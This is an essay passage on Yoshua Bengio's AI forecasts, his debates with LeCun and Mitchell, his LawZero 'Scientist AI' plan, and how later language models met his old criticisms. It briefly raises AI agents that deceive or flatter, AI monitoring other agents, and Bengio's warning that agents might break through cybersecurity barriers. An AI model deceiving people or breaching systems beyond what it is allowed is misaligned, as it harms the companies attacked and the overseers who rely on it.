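None of these quite matches what he said at the time. In 2018 he called it useless to guess a date, and in 2019 he said it could be ten years or 100. His new range of 5 to 20 years overlaps with that. On the public record, he went from declining to give a forecast to giving one, which is a smaller change than cutting an estimate from centuries to years.

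His recollection is still a believable account of what he had assumed in practice. Craig Smith, host of Eye on AI, told him in spring 2023 that he was known for doubting that human-level AI would arrive any time soon. Bengio also recalled reading a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI. He had understood its arguments but carried on as before, because he thought the dangers it described would matter only in the distant future.

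### Objections from Mitchell and LeCun

At the Munk Debate, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it does not. The Hub interviewed all four beforehand.

Mitchell thought people were reading too much into fluent language. She said humans learn how the world works by acting on it from infancy, and much of what they learn never gets written down. Language models only absorb text, so she doubted they could have the same kind of knowledge, and she saw no evidence that AI would soon be able to replace people in every part of life. Bengio had made a similar point in 2018, when he wanted networks to learn by acting, as infants do. In 2023 he still thought models lacked deliberation and planning, and he compared them to people who blurt out whatever comes to mind.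 But he gave more weight to what they could do, including solving puzzles they had not been trained on. When an interviewer asked whether there was any thought behind the results, he replied that he didn't know if thought was occurring inside the interviewer.

LeCun said that language models were missing essential components and that scaling them up would not produce human-level intelligence. He bet that more controllable systems, perhaps able to reason and plan, would replace them within five years. He also said that people would have to build human-level AI deliberately and could make it safe as they went along. Bengio agreed that ingredients were missing. He said that finding them might take a few years or decades, "but can we take a chance?" That is a good argument for preparing early, but it gives no reason to think that human-level AI will probably arrive within 20 years.

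It is unclear how far LeCun's estimate had moved. Bengio wrote in his Senate testimony that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates. In *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, a blog post from the same day, he wrote that "the three of us now believe" it could take a few years or a couple of decades. But in his spoken statement, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he mentioned "many top AI researchers" and named only himself.

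LeCun told The Hub that Hinton used to think human-level AI might be 50 or 100 years away and now thought it was perhaps 20. Tegmark believed that LeCun had shortened his own timelines "a bit" but said that LeCun should speak for himself. Von Wendt, who supported Bengio's side, wrote in his summary *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that LeCun had accepted in the debate that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, although important elements were still missing.

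Eight weeks after Bengio's hearing, LeCun told another Senate committee that the success of language models had surprised him, but that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence" (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023). He pointed out that a child can quickly learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no robot could do. He gave no date and did not mention Bengio's claim. Nothing in his testimony supports "a few years", though he may have accepted "a couple of decades".

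In early 2025 LeCun still said that larger language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI, and Fortune (2025) reported that most academics in the field seemed to agree. He repeated the point in Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Bengio and Hu had written much the same in March 2023. LeCun and Bengio disagree more about how soon researchers might find the missing parts and how dangerous the resulting AI would be.

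### Scientist AI

Bengio was also in Davos that month. According to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026), he said that AI might perform most human tasks within five years, or that progress might slow if the technology hit limits nobody had yet seen. Five years from then is early 2031, so even his faster scenario was consistent with the range of 2028 to 2043 he gave in August 2023.

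By then he was using his ideas about reasoning mainly to make AI safe. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, both of which explicitly represent their uncertainty. This design closely resembles the one he and Hu had suggested for robust reasoning. The paper also cites his 2019 study of how a learner can tell cause from effect.

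He gave up the idea that the system should act. In Goldman's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026), he describes a system that would have no goals of its own and would be built only to make honest predictions about how the world works. He expects that it would have little reason to deceive or flatter anyone, and that people could use it to oversee AI agents built by others.

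Bengio told Goldman that this work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", though he admitted that few people who focus on catastrophic risks share his confidence. His optimism came from a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough, and he still expected the work to take "a reasonable number of years". According to BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), LawZero won $300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany in September 2026. The day before the announcement, Bengio warned that AI agents might become able to get past cybersecurity barriers and "enter any company".

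## Which of his claims about deep learning have held up?

Language models can now do much of what Bengio said deep learning could not. They pass the reading test he set in 2016, handle new combinations of known concepts, and reason well enough to settle old open problems in mathematics. His complaints about how machines learn have held up better. Models still need far more data than a person does to become useful, and they retain little of what they encounter after training.

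### Reading

Bengio's test was whether a machine could answer any question about a paragraph as sensibly as a human would. OpenAI's GPT-5 almost certainly passed it by August 2025, and GPT-4 probably did for most ordinary paragraphs in 2023. The best measurements come from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-wrote. It divides human-level cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and scores models on tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give people. GPT-4 scored 6 points for reading and writing, which includes understanding passages of text, and GPT-5 scored 10.

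Nobody seems to have run the test exactly as Bengio worded it. Both models also scored zero on avoiding made-up facts, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which reworks the same scores. But that weakness mainly affects facts a model has to remember, and in Bengio's test most of the answer is in the paragraph.

The other big unsolved problem he named in 2016 was unsupervised learning, and for text, researchers largely solved the two together. A language model learns by predicting words in ordinary writing, so nobody has to label the text. In their Turing lecture, Bengio and his colleagues explained why labels provide little information. A label that puts an example into one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 categories, while text gives the model something to predict at every word.

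### Combining known concepts

In 2017 Lake and Baroni's networks failed on almost all of SCAN's new "jump" combinations and on most of its long commands. Five years later, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got at least 99% on every version of the test, including the long commands, using a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on code. They gave the model 14 worked examples and no further training. In their method, least-to-most prompting, the model splits a command into shorter ones, then translates these in order, using each answer to help with the next. When they only asked the model to reason step by step, it got about 16% of the long commands right. The model could translate long commands, but people had to show it how to break them up.

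Lake and Baroni returned to the question in 2023 and found that an ordinary network, a small transformer, could learn to be systematic, though only with unusual training and within limits. They trained it on many made-up miniature languages in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so memorizing them didn't help and the network had to learn how to combine words. This time they also tested people, who gave the fully systematic answer about 80% of the time on one such language. The network did about as well and made similar mistakes. On SCAN it got more than 99% of the "jump" combinations right but still failed completely on commands that needed longer outputs than any in its training.

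SCAN is tiny, and a large model's training data may well include text about it. ARC-AGI-2 is harder. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then change a new grid in the same way. Many puzzles require several interacting rules, whereas those in ARC-AGI-1 are generally simpler. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how much this difference affects models of different strength.

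| Model, autumn 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| Reflection Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Weaker models lose most of their score on the harder puzzles, while GPT-6.2 loses less than 3 points. These puzzles are harder in other ways too, so the drop doesn't measure only how well a model combines rules. But the last row makes it hard to maintain that neural networks can't combine rules.

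### Reasoning

Researchers had found that language models answer hard questions better if they write out intermediate steps. Companies then trained reasoning models to do this well. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its own model, R1, in January 2025.

DeepSeek began with a large language model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer. The program gave each attempt a reward r, mainly for being correct, and DeepSeek compared that reward with the rest of the group:

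A = (r − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then made the steps in an attempt more likely if A was positive and less likely if it was negative. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Similar training had not worked well on earlier models, probably because they too rarely reached a right answer.

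DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 model, without giving it human-written reasoning to imitate. This training raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1, which also learned from some selected examples, scored 79.8%.

By late 2026, the best models could do research calculations. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists and gave them to AI agents without hints. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The team first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found the errors were in the experts' solutions.

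Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, which suggests that it had memorized much of the physics literature. But memory alone would not have been enough. One problem adapted a published calculation about black strings, relatives of black holes, from five dimensions to four. Astra adjusted the formulas correctly, while two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as Bengio would have predicted in 2019.

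All of these problems called for known techniques. Chandra and colleagues also had the impression, but could not quantify it, that agents were poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to more manageable ones when stuck. But AI had already gone beyond known techniques in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues note that it had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

Another example is the invariant subspace problem. An operator turns each vector in a space into another, and a subspace is invariant if the operator keeps all of its vectors inside it. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind that quantum physicists use, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude proving that some of these operators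 do not.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that Claude built the counterexample as a limit of operators that extend simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces. On 5 November, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier, related question. OpenAI had kept the building blocks of its operator separate. Claude linked copies of one block through small perturbations and had its proof by 14 November. In Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), three proof checkers accepted an independent rebuild of the formal version, and the auditors confirmed that the formal version states the Hilbert-space problem.

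In a November 2024 article for the Financial Times, which a Chinese blog reprinted as *人工智能正在学会思考* (2024), Bengio wrote that System 2 lets people combine knowledge "in coherent but novel ways". Claude's proof fits that description. He also thought o1 still struggled with complex plans. In a September 2025 talk, *The future of AI* (2025), he rated AI's planning as worse than humans' but improving exponentially. Claude worked on its proof for at least nine days, but it is unclear how much people guided the work, so the proof is weaker evidence about planning than about reasoning.

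### Cause and effect

A model that has read that rain makes people open umbrellas can repeat this even if it can't work out causes for itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of that ability because it uses unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Each move is an intervention in Bengio's sense, and the player has to infer the rules and the goal from what changes.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives early scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026. Astra later scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored up to 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The 62.7% is probably the fairer comparison with the earlier scores.

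ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. With the better software, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It took notes on objects, positions and rules in its own compact shorthand, which it used to plan ahead.

Bengio's claim that machines could not grasp cause and effect therefore no longer holds for small, orderly worlds. But in ARC-AGI-3's games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the player is free to experiment. Many real causal questions are harder. If patients who take a drug live longer, a doctor has to ask whether they were healthier to begin with, and may not be able to run a trial. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this kind of reasoning, or whether a model can infer causes from shifting probabilities,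 the problem that Bengio's group worked on in 2019.

### Data and memory

Astra's results also bear on sample complexity, which Bengio and colleagues defined in the Turing lecture as the number of examples a learner needs to generalize well on a new task. By that definition, machines have caught up with people in these games. The agents of 2018 started with no prior knowledge, while Astra, like a person, started with a great deal, which it had gained from earlier training.

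Models acquire that knowledge very inefficiently. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A child is exposed to fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, the model was trained on more than 100,000 times as much text. The ratio is only a rough guide, since children also see, touch and act, and no child learns as many facts as the model did. But it is so large that Bengio was clearly right about the gap. He did underestimate how far companies could get by simply collecting more text.

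Once training ends, an ordinary language model's connection strengths stay fixed. It can use new information in its input, including information that other software has saved and supplied again, but it doesn't absorb that information as a person would. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
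|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

The total lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, which is questionable if human-level AI has to do everything a person can. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* shows how much this can affect a score. GPT-5 had full marks for working memory with text, partial marks with images, and none with sound. The ordinary average of its working-memory scores is 43.8%, but the geometric mean, which drops sharply when any one score is close to zero, is 1.9%.

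These scores are from 2025, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed none for newer models. Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% shows that better software for keeping earlier work can help a lot, but that is memory within one game. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (2026) describes a more direct attempt. In November 2026, researchers from several North American universities reported a language model that improves by rewriting its own connection strengths. Lasting learning of this kind is still at the research stage, and it is the most important ability on Bengio's old list that machines have yet to match.

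### Physical skill

In his September 2025 talk, Bengio named reasoning, planning and bodily control as the three main gaps on the way to human-level AI. He said AI could cause major harm without bodily control, but that having it could make the harm much more severe.

An AI with poor control of a body might still be human-level by Bengio's definition, which concerns cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills because they wanted to measure mental rather than physical ability. Physical skill is more relevant to Bengio's 2018 view that networks needed to learn by acting on the world. Language models got much further than he had expected by learning from text that people had already written.

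### The mechanisms he proposed

The clearest success among Bengio's own ideas is attention, which he introduced for machine translation with Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho in 2014. When a network processes a word, it produces a list of numbers called a query, q. Every word it can look at has a key, k, and a value, v. The network multiplies the query by each key to see how well they match, converts the results into weights a that add up to 1, and combines the values:

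output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

If the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is mostly the first word's value. A transformer stacks many layers of this operation, and today's leading language models are built around it. In their Turing lecture, Bengio and his colleagues called transformers an initial step towards recombining knowledge in new situations, so part of what he wanted existed before he changed his estimate.

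The resemblance is looser for his other ideas. DeepSeek's base model sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, using about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. His group's modular networks similarly activated only the most relevant modules. But DeepSeek's experts have no memory of their own, and nobody designed them to represent separate objects or causes. Written reasoning also works a little like the small "conscious" state in the consciousness prior, since the model commits to one token at a time and each choice affects what follows.

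DeepSeek's recipe does not include the sparse factor graph, training on causal interventions, or generative flow networks. Other companies publish too little about their designs to rule out their use of these methods, but there is no public sign that the methods were responsible for the progress in reasoning.

### Was scaling enough?

Someone who thinks Bengio was wrong can point out that reasoning models are still transformers, an architecture from 2017, and that reinforcement learning is much older. Companies made these models by rewarding large language models for right answers and spending more on computing, without having to build in causal variables or a separate world model. On this view, the fundamental barrier that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton described in 2021 did not exist.

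His defenders can reply that he said only that "simply scaling up" would not be enough and that networks needed new ways to learn, and that he never ruled out neural networks or more computing. DeepSeek raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0% without enlarging the network, by rewarding successful reasoning where earlier training had rewarded predicting the next word. GPT-4, which Bengio thought was mainly a scaled-up version of its predecessor, got no points for on-the-spot reasoning. IEEE Spectrum reported that GPT-4.5's underwhelming performance added to doubts about scaling, since it was then OpenAI's largest model, and helped persuade researchers to give models more time to reason.

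In his Financial Times article, Bengio described o1 as having the internal deliberation that neural networks had lacked, but he also called the extra time it spent on answers "a new form of computational scaling".

His defenders have the better case on the literal claim. The large gains in reasoning came after companies changed what they trained models to do, and nobody has shown that next-word prediction alone would have produced them. But the change was modest compared with the research programme he laid out in 2019, and it depended on scaling, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already gets some answers right. Bengio closed his keynote with the hypothesis that System 2 relies on good System 1 abilities. That hypothesis was correct, and it should have made him more optimistic about scaling.
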